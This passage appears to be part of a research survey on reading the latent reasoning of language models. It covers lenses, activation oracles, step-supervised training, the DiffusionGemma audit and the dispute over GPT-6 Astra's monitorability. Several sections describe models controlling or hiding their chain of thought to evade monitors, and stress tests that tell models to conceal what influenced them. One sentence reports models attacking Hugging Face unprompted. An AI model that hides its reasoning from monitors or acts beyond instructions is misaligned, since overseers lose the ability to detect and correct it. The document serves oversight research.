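The blogger who repeated the team problem on CODI tried two tuned lenses, which ought to be able to correct for a difference in format between latent vectors and text. The lens trained on CODI's own latent vectors did worse than the one trained on the text of maths problems. It mostly reproduced the last layer's readout, and it failed on hidden states from outside latent reasoning.

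The blogger suspects overfitting and infers that latent vectors must still be close to ordinary text. Both may be true, but the training target is also a problem. The model doesn't output a word at a latent position, so a tuned lens there can only be trained to match the logit lens readout of the last layer. A lens that reproduces this readout has done what it was trained to do, and more data wouldn't help. A better target would be something the model does later, which is what the Jacobian lens uses.

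The choice of training vectors also changed the lens's output. When the blogger trained it on the first, third and fifth vectors, it produced numbers almost everywhere, even before latent reasoning began. Training on the second, fourth and sixth produced more words and line breaks. Most versions showed "therefore" only after the third vector, but a version trained on the fifth vector alone also showed it earlier. The early "therefore" probably came from the lens, but someone who had only that version might conclude that the model finishes its reasoning early.

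### Models that describe hidden states in words

Another approach trains a language model to answer questions about hidden states in full sentences, where a lens gives only a list of words. This task is called LatentQA, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained general-purpose models for it in *Activation Oracles*.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add a hidden state v from the studied model to the oracle's own state h at each placeholder:

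h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so states from different layers arrive at the same strength.

The training set has about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about instructions the studied model received, and in others it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicts the words just before or after the passage that the hidden states came from, a task that needs no human labels. More varied training generally helped. The full mixture gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test.

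The compute needed to train the oracle seems to grow roughly in line with the size of the model. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90, on a newer chip, for a 70-billion-parameter one. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word that they had been trained never to say. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that uses a model's internals. This is progress on broadly trained models, though the oracle still failed on most attempts.

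iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, an informal write-up, comes closest to a test on a latent reasoner. It describes an oracle for a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B. The oracle's answers were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, it output "72", the final answer to the problem. iter.ca attributes this to the training tasks, which all involved the final answer, so the oracle learned to predict that and little else.

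Better training tasks are hard to find. To teach an oracle that a vector holds the first subtotal, someone must already know that it does. Karvonen and colleagues could avoid labels because each of their hidden states came from a passage of text, so the oracle could be trained to predict the surrounding words. A latent vector has only the question before it and the answer after it. iter.ca proposes training a model to write ordinary text whose final hidden state matches a given latent vector. This would at least give researchers something to check the translation against, but it was still only a plan.

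### Following the path without reading the words

Researchers can also study how latent vectors move, which needs no vocabulary at all. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* treats the six latent vectors z₁ to z₆ as points on a path and measures each move between them:

- size of a move: ‖zₜ₊₁ − zₜ‖
- change of direction: the cosine between one move and the next, where 1 means straight on and −1 means a reversal
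- expansion: λ = log(size of this move / size of the previous move)

If one move has length 10 and the next has length 5, λ = log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the path is contracting. The paper applies these measures to CODI and Coconut on GPT-2 small, using 8,792 school maths problems. CODI's moves tend to stay the same size or shrink. Coconut has a sharp burst of expansion at the third step, which the paper interprets as the model exploring several lines of reasoning.

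That interpretation goes well beyond the measurements. The paper also finds that Coconut makes an unusually small move between its second and third vectors. Any normal-sized move after a small one gives a high λ, so the burst may not be exploration. CODI's moves often reverse direction, which fits its alternation between numbers and formatting marks. But consecutive moves between unrelated random points also have an average cosine of about −0.5 in a space with many dimensions, so reversals alone aren't a sign of organised reasoning.

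These measures also depend little on what the model is reasoning about. The profiles look much the same for all seven kinds of maths problem, and the average paths for right and wrong answers nearly coincide in the paper's simplest plots. The paper links correct answers in CODI to shorter paths in its main text but to slightly longer ones in its appendix. Small amounts of noise in the question moved the latent vectors further when the model was going to answer incorrectly, which is the most useful result for an overseer. This might become a warning signal for tasks where no tool can read the steps, but it wouldn't show what had gone wrong.

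Chang and colleagues trained a function to assign each latent state an "energy" that falls at every step, and it did so in 99 per cent of reasoning chains. However, latent vectors clearly differ by position, so the function could succeed just by detecting whether a vector came second or fifth.

### Training each vector to hold a step

Developers can also make the vectors easier to read in the first place. SIM-CoT, a training method that Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, designed as an addition to Coconut or CODI, gives each latent vector a written step to represent. During training, a second language model (the auxiliary decoder) receives one latent vector zₖ and has to write out the matching step sₖ. Its errors form an extra part of the loss:

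L(step) = − Σₖ log p(sₖ | zₖ)

On the team problem, the decoder would have to write "3 + 5 = 8" from the first vector alone, without seeing the question. If it can't, training adjusts both the vector and the decoder. Developers remove the decoder after training, so it doesn't slow the finished model, and they can put it back to read a vector.

Wei and colleagues developed the method because Coconut broke down when they gave it more latent vectors. Accuracy generally improved as they went from one vector to four, then collapsed to 12.5 per cent at five. (They probably count one vector for each written step that training replaces, since they give Coconut's default as three and Hao and colleagues used six.) In the failed models, the vectors became nearly identical and moved away from the vocabulary. They still decoded to numbers, but almost never to operators such as plus and minus.

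This is direct evidence that latent vectors can drift away from words, but the models also reasoned worse when this happened. The drifted vectors contained little information, so a tool that found little in them would have been accurate. With SIM-CoT, the models stayed stable at 8 and 16 latents.

The extra supervision also improved accuracy. On GPT-2, it raised Coconut from 36.6 to 44.8 per cent on school maths, above the 42.7 per cent of a model trained to write out its steps. CODI gained only 0.6 points on GPT-2, but 3.4, 1.5 and 3.0 points on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. So at these sizes, making vectors more readable doesn't have to make a model less accurate. But the training needs a second model of the same design and a written solution divided into steps.

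Written solutions will be scarcer outside maths, although a decoder has an advantage over the logit lens there because it can write a whole sentence. A more basic limitation is that the training only requires a vector to contain its step, so the model could also use the vector's spare capacity for something the decoder never mentions.

### Replacing vectors with a learned code

Discrete latent reasoning limits that spare room. In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn written solutions into images, which an existing text-recognition model compresses into a few vectors. They then replace each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list of 10,000 codes. The codes become extra tokens in the language model's vocabulary, and the model learns to produce a short series of them before its answer. A separate decoder turns the codes back into text.

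Each code carries at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. Qwen3-4B, one of the models in the study, used an average of 6.5 codes on school maths, so a chain of average length carries at most about 86 bits. A single vector in Llama 3.2 1B has a nominal capacity of 32,768 bits. A chain of codes is therefore much closer to written reasoning in an unfamiliar language than to a series of Coconut's vectors. The chain does affect the answers, since average accuracy on four maths tests fell by 12.4 points when the researchers cut it off after four steps.

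The table shows how much accuracy the codes lose relative to written reasoning on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It gives the percentage of problems that three sizes of Qwen3-VL solved. The continuous vectors come from Render-of-Thought, another method that learns from images of written solutions.

| Model size | Direct answer | Continuous vectors | Codes | Codes, after reinforcement learning | Written steps |
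|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 20.8 | 24.0 | 29.4 | 34.0 | 29.2 |
| 4 billion | 29.4 | 33.2 | 35.4 | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| 8 billion | 33.5 | 37.8 | 39.8 | 54.0 | 69.4 |

The codes beat the continuous vectors at every size. The model that wrote out its steps had no reinforcement learning here, so the fairest comparison is with the plain "Codes" column. The two are level at 2 billion parameters, but written reasoning leads by 20 points at 4 billion and 30 at 8 billion. Much of this gap must come from compression, since the codes replace about 300 written tokens with fewer than 30. Still, developers of larger models would have a stronger reason to prefer ordinary text.

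The comparison with other latent methods is less reliable than it appears in the table. On school maths with Llama 3.2 1B, the paper reports 43.4 per cent accuracy for codes and 13.3 per cent for CODI, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe got 56.0 per cent from CODI on the same base model. The low figure comes from an earlier paper's version of CODI, so we can't conclude that codes are more accurate than a well-trained continuous model.

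### When the description is the decoder's own guess

The decoded text often reads like a solution but gets facts wrong. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoder wrote that 3 × 60 = 180 "miles", then 180 × 3 = 540. In another, it changed Eliza's name to Ethan and gave her "extra comic pays". Chang, Liu and colleagues consider these errors inconsequential because the arithmetic is right.

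The decoder's failure is harder to excuse in a third example, which asks how many years a lemon tree will take to make a profit. The tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to look after, and it produces 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. The model correctly answered 1. In the decoder's account, the model multiplied 90 by 1.5 to get 135, then multiplied 135 by 12. Those steps don't lead to 1, so the account doesn't explain the answer.

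Even the correct arithmetic about James would look the same whether or not the model calculated that way. The standard solution counts the sprints first (3 × 3 = 9, then 9 × 60 = 540), while the decoder multiplied in a different order. Perhaps the model used that order too, or perhaps the codes held only the numbers and the decoder, trained on a huge number of written solutions, filled in a plausible calculation.

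This is the main weakness of every learned decoder, and it could grow as decoders improve. If a model solved the team problem as 8 × 3, a decoder trained on thousands of standard solutions might still report the usual steps. The decoder would be most misleading when the model reasons unusually, which is when an overseer most needs an accurate account. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. Natural language autoencoders also produce false statements.

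Several checks can catch guessing. The simplest is to hide the question from the decoder so that it can't solve the problem itself. SIM-CoT and the discrete method both do this, although a vector that contains the question's numbers could still let the decoder do the arithmetic. The discrete method weakens this safeguard during reinforcement learning by rewarding the model when a separate language model, which is given both the question and the decoded text, reaches the right answer. This encourages codes that decode into helpful text, whether or not the text describes what the model did.

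Another check is to ask the oracle about information that the input doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle hidden states from a prompt containing only a person's name. An oracle that only reconstructed the prompt couldn't name the person's favourite food. On open-weight models, the oracle's accuracy was about 14 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained copy of the model. So the oracle read some information from the hidden states, but most of its answers were wrong.

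The wording of a question can also bias the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed and averaging the two results. This cancels a preference for whichever option comes last, but it wouldn't cancel a bias that doesn't depend on the order, such as a tendency to answer "in evaluation" for odd-looking prompts.

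Oracles can also make the opposite error and miss information that a hidden state contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what a hidden state represents from what an oracle can put into words. If an oracle doesn't mention deception, for instance, that is weak evidence that the hidden state doesn't represent it.

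The most convincing checks change the model's internal states. If the decoder reports a subtotal, swapping that subtotal for another should change the answer to match, as in the CODI patching experiments. The discrete-code study didn't include a test like this. For forward chaining, researchers can run a similar check by editing the question. They can also delete everything the description leaves out and see whether the model still works, as the DiffusionGemma team did to test their interpretation.

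### The audit of DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma is a text-diffusion model, which drafts a whole block of text at once and then revises it. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe how it works:

1. It starts with a "canvas" of 256 positions, each filled with a random token.
2. It reads the prompt and the whole canvas and calculates a probability for every word at every position.
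3. It draws a token for each position, keeps the ones it is most certain of and replaces the others with random tokens.
4. For each position, it also passes on a vector that mixes the embeddings of all the words in proportion to their probabilities.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 48 times, though 12 to 16 is usually enough.

For longer answers, the model fills several canvases in turn.

The vectors in step 4 could carry reasoning that never appears in the tokens. To measure how much, at most, Engels and colleagues calculated the model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read. If people can't read the vectors, the depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the ordinary model that DiffusionGemma is based on. If they can, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. Almost all of the difference in depth between the two models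 therefore depends on whether people can read the vectors.

To find out, the team removed most of the information in the vectors. At each position, they kept the probabilities of the most likely words and made all the others equal, which erased the ranking among unlikely words. Performance on tests of coding, competition maths and graduate-level science stayed normal when they kept either the top eight words or every word with a probability above 3 per cent.

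This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the model needs almost none of the information a reader would miss. A small limitation is that the model still receives the exact probabilities of the remaining words, which could in principle carry a hidden signal. The result is also an average, so the deleted information may matter on some individual problems.

The remaining words also have to make sense to a reader. The team compared them with the model's final text on 800 prompts from real users. With the 3 per cent threshold, over 85 per cent of the words, even in the first steps, matched or were similar in meaning to the final word at that position or a nearby one, so most of what passes between steps is a rough draft of the answer. The top-eight rule left many more words unexplained, especially in late steps, when the model gives one word nearly all the probability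 and the other seven are probably noise.

Following how the draft develops is harder. When asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning, the model first wrote 9. It then filled in the reasoning and changed the 9 to 8, which is correct. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and then replaced it. The 3 was necessary for the calculation but didn't appear in the finished text, so an overseer would have needed the intermediate drafts to see it.

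When the team gave monitors the finished text, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were about equally monitorable. The answers in these tests spanned many canvases, and each finished canvas is ordinary text that the model reads before starting the next. The result doesn't show how well a monitor would do if all the important reasoning took place within one canvas.

Reading the drafts would add to the work of monitoring. Even with only one candidate word per position, 12 to 16 steps would produce 12 to 16 times as much text to check.

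### Is a diffusion model a fair comparison?

DiffusionGemma is far larger than the CODI models that people have tried to read, and its training was much broader, yet its intermediate vectors are readable. Size and breadth are therefore not enough to make such vectors unreadable. DiffusionGemma is much weaker evidence about what would happen to CODI or Coconut at the same size.

The main difference is how the vectors are made. Coconut feeds back its raw hidden state, while DiffusionGemma converts the state into word probabilities and then mixes the corresponding embeddings, much as Soft Thinking does. It passes actual tokens along with these mixtures. Each step also works towards the final text, a little like Ouro's training, which scores every loop, whereas a latent vector in CODI only has to help with the answer.

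The rest of DiffusionGemma isn't unusually transparent. Engels and colleagues struggled to get the logit lens to work on the layers between one draft and the next. As in an ordinary model, people can read what passes from one step to the next much more easily than the computation that produces it.

Engels and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for future latent reasoning models, or even for diffusion models with larger canvases. Heavy reinforcement learning on final answers could also make the vectors more opaque, because a mixture of words is readable only as long as the model uses those words in their usual sense.

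The audit also doesn't show how this kind of readability affects accuracy. It compares DiffusionGemma only with a restricted version of itself, which was no less accurate. Someone would have to train a similar model that passes its raw hidden states between steps and test whether it reasons better. If it does, developers will have a reason to give up the readable design.

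## How much reasoning do leading models already do without writing it down?

Leading models can already do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down, and newer ones can do more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can, without writing any steps, solve maths problems that take a person about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post about the model's safety documents, reports both this estimate and AISI's warning that it may be too high.

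Figures like this suggest how soon overseers may need to read the internals of large, broadly trained models. They don't show whether those internals are readable, because researchers get the figures only by scoring the models' answers.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

The dispute over Astra began in September 2026, two days before the model's release, with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. An anonymous source told the outlet that Astra uses recurrent depth, the looping design used in Huginn and Ouro. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that only part of the model loops.

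Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. Hashim (2026) points out in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki didn't deny the looping. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. OpenAI has in effect acknowledged the technique but doesn't appear to have said which layers loop or how many times.

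If GPT-4 ran, say, 100 layers for each token, Astra would run at most 200, about as many as the much smaller Ouro-2.6B. So Astra must still write down much of its harder reasoning.

But depth is a poor guide to how much a model does in each pass, because better training can make the same number of layers do more. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. He also attributes this to models' growing skill at manipulating their own reasoning, and to training that increasingly mixes reasoning with communication that OpenAI has to supervise.

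Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the news about looping, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He was most concerned that developers would scale up looping until models did nearly all their reasoning in latent space. In July 2026, several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Greenblatt said he and the other investigators of the attack had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought.

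Pachocki's statement reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true", but he then welcomed the news that Astra's opaque serial depth, the measure that Engels and colleagues used for DiffusionGemma, seemed to have risen only slightly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still saw a race to the bottom, since other companies might loop much more.

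OpenAI's leaders had already endorsed the principle that developers should consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Pachocki co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which asks developers to do this. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that people on both sides of the dispute helped write the 2025 paper.

### What Astra leaves out of its written reasoning

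OpenAI disclosed more about Astra's monitorability than about its architecture. It said in the system card, the safety report released with the model, that Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The Stack quotes the company as saying that Astra writes shorter chains and more of them are empty or nearly empty.

When models reason without writing it down, monitors that see only the chain of thought become less effective than other monitors. Monitors that also see the model's actions still work reliably, according to Tomek Korbak, who was then studying the problem at OpenAI.

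Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought in ways that would make them harder to monitor. In tests on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra successfully controlled its chain of thought in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

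Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and saw no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. When OpenAI gave Astra a separate maths task to do without alerting a monitor, Astra could solve the task. However, a monitor that had access to everything and was told to look for unrelated maths always detected the hidden work.

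OpenAI infers that Astra can mostly evade monitoring only on tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that written reasoning can help with a plan without revealing it, just as a notebook of train times could help someone plotting a revolution. This is a good objection because an overseer needs to see the incriminating step, and the model might be able to work out that step in one forward pass, without writing it down, even if the rest of the plan takes longer reasoning.

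### Better text prediction brings more unwritten reasoning

OpenAI says it is confident that changes to Astra's architecture didn't cause the decline in monitorability. It links the decline to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without written reasoning. In November it published a broader study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which tracks two proxies for monitorability:

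- no-CoT capability, or how well a model does without writing a chain of thought;
- CoT controllability, or how well it can shape its chain of thought on request.

The study found that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

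perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

A likely reason for the link is that human writing often skips steps. If a text states the team problem and then immediately gives the answer, 24, a model can predict "24" reliably only if it works out or recalls the answer within one pass. Training for better prediction therefore also rewards some unwritten reasoning.

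OpenAI's published perplexity scores also fit the timing of the decline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that they hardly changed over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. They began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 scored far better than GPT-5.2. If perplexity drives no-CoT capability, unwritten reasoning should have grown quickly in 2026, as it seems to have. But the scores come from a small amount of text, and a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison with the oldest models.

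OpenAI concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though it calls both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out when allowed to. No-CoT capability therefore shows how much reasoning a model could leave out, which may be more than it leaves out in ordinary use.

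### Measurements from outside OpenAI

AISI's 30-minute figure is a time horizon, which measures how hard a problem a model can solve by how long a person would need to solve it. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that Astra's general ability would predict a time horizon of only 5 to 9 minutes. Some of the test problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the 30-minute figure. AISI also had limited time and couldn't finish its tests of how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent.

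Other outsiders have seen signs of the same ability. Greenblatt wrote that Astra seems able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). Wang and colleagues cite two more results from 2026. Subramani found that Astra does well on questions that require several linked facts, and Nanda found that it can solve complex reasoning tasks without a chain of thought.

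draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly correlates with the no-CoT capability of the models developers build from it. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary, the post estimates that an unreleased OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes with no visible reasoning. The uncertainty runs from 15 to 50 minutes, and the trend would reach an hour in 2027.

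These estimates are of the same order as AISI's. The unreleased model's figure is lower even though it should be stronger than Astra, so AISI's estimate may be too high, or the tasks may differ. Either way, tens of minutes of human work is far more than the two or three sums that researchers have read in CODI's latent vectors.

AISI's pre-release tests also show this trend. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

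### Is looping part of the cause?

OpenAI says that looping can raise no-CoT capability in general but had little effect on Astra's monitorability. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping explains Astra's short chains of thought. He thinks a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 highlights his comparison with two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer tokens.

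This explains why a chain might be shorter, but not why Astra has greater control over what the chain contains. Korbak reported that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. This suggests that training is at least part of the cause.

The strongest sign that something besides perplexity raised Astra's no-CoT capability comes from draganover's analysis. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its trend line, which makes Astra look normal. When draganover fitted the line to earlier models only, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, according to Barlark. A gap that large is hard to attribute to chance, although standard deviations can exaggerate a modest difference when a few earlier models happen to lie close to the line. The gap also doesn't establish that looping is the cause, because Astra differs from its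 predecessors in other ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

Wang and colleagues could isolate the effect of looping because Ouro lets researchers change the number of loops without changing anything else. In October 2026, they ran both sizes of Ouro with four, six and eight loops on eight sets of questions. Each question came with a hint, such as a user's guess at the answer, and a second model judged whether Ouro's written reasoning admitted to using it. The score compares how often the reasoning does so with how often the hint must have mattered:

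score = (share of correct answers that credit the hint) / (share of correct answers that depend on the hint), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose a model gets 80 per cent of answers right with the hint and 20 per cent without it. At least 60 of every 80 correct answers, or 75 per cent, then depend on the hint. If the model's reasoning credits the hint in 45 per cent of its correct answers, the score is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

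The researchers also ran stress tests, telling the model to conceal what influenced its answer. In these tests, more loops made the model's reasoning less revealing on three of the eight sets. The table gives Ouro-1.4B's percentage scores in one of these tests.

| Questions | 4 loops (default) | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 |

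The scores hardly changed on the other five sets. The logic result is the most dramatic but is based on the fewest questions, at most 50. The declines don't seem to be explained by changes in accuracy, which had almost no correlation with changes in monitorability across the 32 combinations of model, question set and stress test.

Running Ouro-1.4B for eight loops instead of its default four doubles its depth from 96 layers to 192. So keeping a model's depth within a factor of two doesn't guarantee that its written reasoning stays equally revealing. But a model designed to run at that depth might behave differently.

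Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically less monitorable. The models differ in their training data and methods, which could hide a small effect or create a false one. Together with the Ouro results, the comparison suggests that the amount of looping affects monitorability more than whether a model loops at all.

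### What outsiders can examine

Outsiders can study Astra's answers and actions, but without access to its internal states they can't apply the logit lens, probes or patching. Its behaviour without written reasoning is also hard to study, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode that switches reasoning off. OpenAI's stated reason is that the mode isn't useful enough.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any interpretability results on Astra's loops. It says in the system card that it is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activations, and Pachocki wants to combine these with chain-of-thought monitoring. His statement about depth gives an upper limit on how much computation can happen between tokens, but neither he nor the system card specifies what a loop's states contain or whether anyone at OpenAI can decode them.

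Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) accompanied the November release of an open-weights model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. The announcement covers mechanistic interpretability, capability without chain of thought, and monitorability, so at least one company has published work on the internals of its own looped model.

Inkling 2 Mini is small enough to run on a laptop, but it solves 48.2 per cent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. A month earlier, Wang and colleagues had left out coding and agent tasks because these were too hard for the open looped models then available. Anyone can now take the tools that researchers used to find "Italy" in Ouro's second loop and try them on a looped model that does practical work.

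## What measurements would show how fast the difficulty grows?

The most informative measurement would be how much effort it takes to recover a fixed share of the reasoning a model uses, at three or more sizes of the same model family. No such series seems to exist for latent reasoning. Published studies mostly count how often a tool finds the expected numbers, at no more than two model sizes, so they can't show how fast the difficulty grows.

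### A readability score

A score needs only three quantities, all in percentage points of accuracy:

- U is what a model loses when researchers replace its latent vectors with average ones, which hold nothing specific to the problem.
- G is what it regains when they rebuild the vectors from nothing but a reader's description of them.
- C is what a matched control regains when they treat its extra positions the same way.

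score = (G − C) / U

The reader has to use the same tool and effort on both models, such as the logit lens and one hour per hundred problems. CODI on Llama 3.2 1B loses 25 points when averaged vectors replace its own. If the reader's descriptions restored 18 of those points, and 3 points in a pause-token model, the score would be (18 − 3) / 25 = 0.6.

Information that the model doesn't use can't raise G, but a simple search can count it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the correct answer among the ten most likely words at the answer position in about half of the problems their models got wrong. A search would count those answers as decoded even though the models gave different ones.

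Matched controls can show the same intermediate numbers, so subtracting C is needed to remove what the tool would find without any latent reasoning. An overseer who only wants to know where an answer came from might not care about this correction, so studies should also publish G / U.

Cywinski and colleagues came close to measuring G / U. They found that vectors averaged over problems that shared only the two subtotals restored as much accuracy as CODI's own vectors, so G / U was close to 1 on those problems. But they took the subtotals from the answer key, whereas a full test would require the reader to find them, and they had no matched control.

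The score becomes unreliable when U is small. An error of 2 points in G shifts CODI's score by 0.08, but it shifts Coconut's score on the same Llama model by 0.34, because Coconut loses only 5.8 points with averaged vectors. Researchers could try harder problems until U reaches about 10 points, and report no score if it never does.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since a model's probabilities can change a lot before its answer does. Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, use probabilities to measure how well latent vectors T replace written reasoning:

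R(T) = 1 − KL(T) / KL(nothing)

KL(T) measures how much the model's predictions for the final tokens change when T replaces the written steps, and KL(nothing) measures how much they change when the steps are removed. If these are 0.5 and 2, R is 0.75. Seddik and Fard compare this R with the R for a random vector and for a vector from another question. On GSM8k, CODI and SIM-CoT recovered most of the written reasoning and scored higher than both comparison vectors. Methods that need no training, such as Soft Thinking, recovered little on 23 varied reasoning tasks, and vectors from the wrong question did about as well.

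R doesn't measure readability, which Seddik and Fard exclude as "a property of an observer", but it would if T were rebuilt from a reader's description. The natural language autoencoders introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) could do the rebuilding, although someone would have to train one for latent vectors.

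### Why two sizes can't give a trend

In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's forward-chaining tests, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the share of correct answers with a verified solution by up to 49 points for Coconut and at most 8 for CODI. The small Coconut's share was 93 per cent under the most lenient rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the 49-point drop started from there. Each of these curves passes through both points:

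| Assumption | 124 million | 1.2 billion | 12 billion | 124 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of points lost each time | 93 | 44 | −5 | −54 |
| Same proportion lost each time | 93 | 44 | 21 | 10 |
| S-shaped curve (straight in log-odds) | 93 | 44 | 4 | 0.3 |
| One drop, then no change | 93 | 44 | 44 | 44 |

The straight line predicts an impossible negative percentage at 12 billion parameters. It reaches zero at about 10 billion, and sooner if the 49-point drop started from one of the stricter rules. The other three curves give possible values, but their predictions for 12 billion span 40 points, and we can't tell from the data which is most accurate. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so we can't use the fit to estimate the line's error.

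CODI's drop of 8 points could be chance. The tests used 460 problems and counted only those a model answered correctly. If the two CODI models were as accurate on these as on the full test set, that leaves about 190 and 260 problems, and the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points. Coconut's drop is too large to be explained by the limited number of problems, but each model came from a single training run, and another run might give a different result.

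Testing a third model size would help a lot, and much of the work is done. Chang and colleagues have already trained both methods on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, close relatives of the 1-billion-parameter model. Their CODI models solved 58.9 and 60.7 per cent of GSM8k, compared with 56.0 per cent for Dilgren and Wiegreffe's smaller model. Since accuracy is this close, the larger models' correct answers shouldn't include many more long problems, where the reasoning is harder to interpret. Running the same forward-chaining test on all three Llama sizes would show the effect of size more clearly than the existing comparison, which includes GPT-2, an older model with a different design.

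### A grid of size, breadth and training

Researchers would have to vary model size, task breadth and training signal one at a time to separate the explanations. The table shows how far existing models allow this.

| Training signal and tasks | Parameters, in billions | What people have read |
|---|---|---|
| Written solutions, school maths | 0.1 to 8 | Solutions at 0.1 and 1 |
| Written solutions, maths and everyday questions | 1 | Maths subtotals only |
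| Written solutions, many kinds of task | None found | Nothing |
| General text, every loop scored (Ouro) | 1.4 and 2.6 | Single concepts in short prompts, at 2.6 |
| General text, last loop scored (Huginn) | 3.5 | Single concepts in short prompts |
| Reward for right answers only | Up to 8 | Nothing |

The rows with the fewest entries matter most for the original warning. Seddik and Fard's audit has the same gap, because it tests trained methods only on GSM8k and uses varied tasks only to test methods that need no training.

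Massoli and colleagues' paired looped models are the best example of changing only the training signal, but they are small and only recall invented facts. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer a template for larger models. They trained looped models from scratch on general text, each with 730 million parameters, 112 layers of computation and 336 billion training tokens. Starting from Ouro's design, they changed one feature at a time until they reached Huginn's. They also trained ordinary models of matching size and matching depth.

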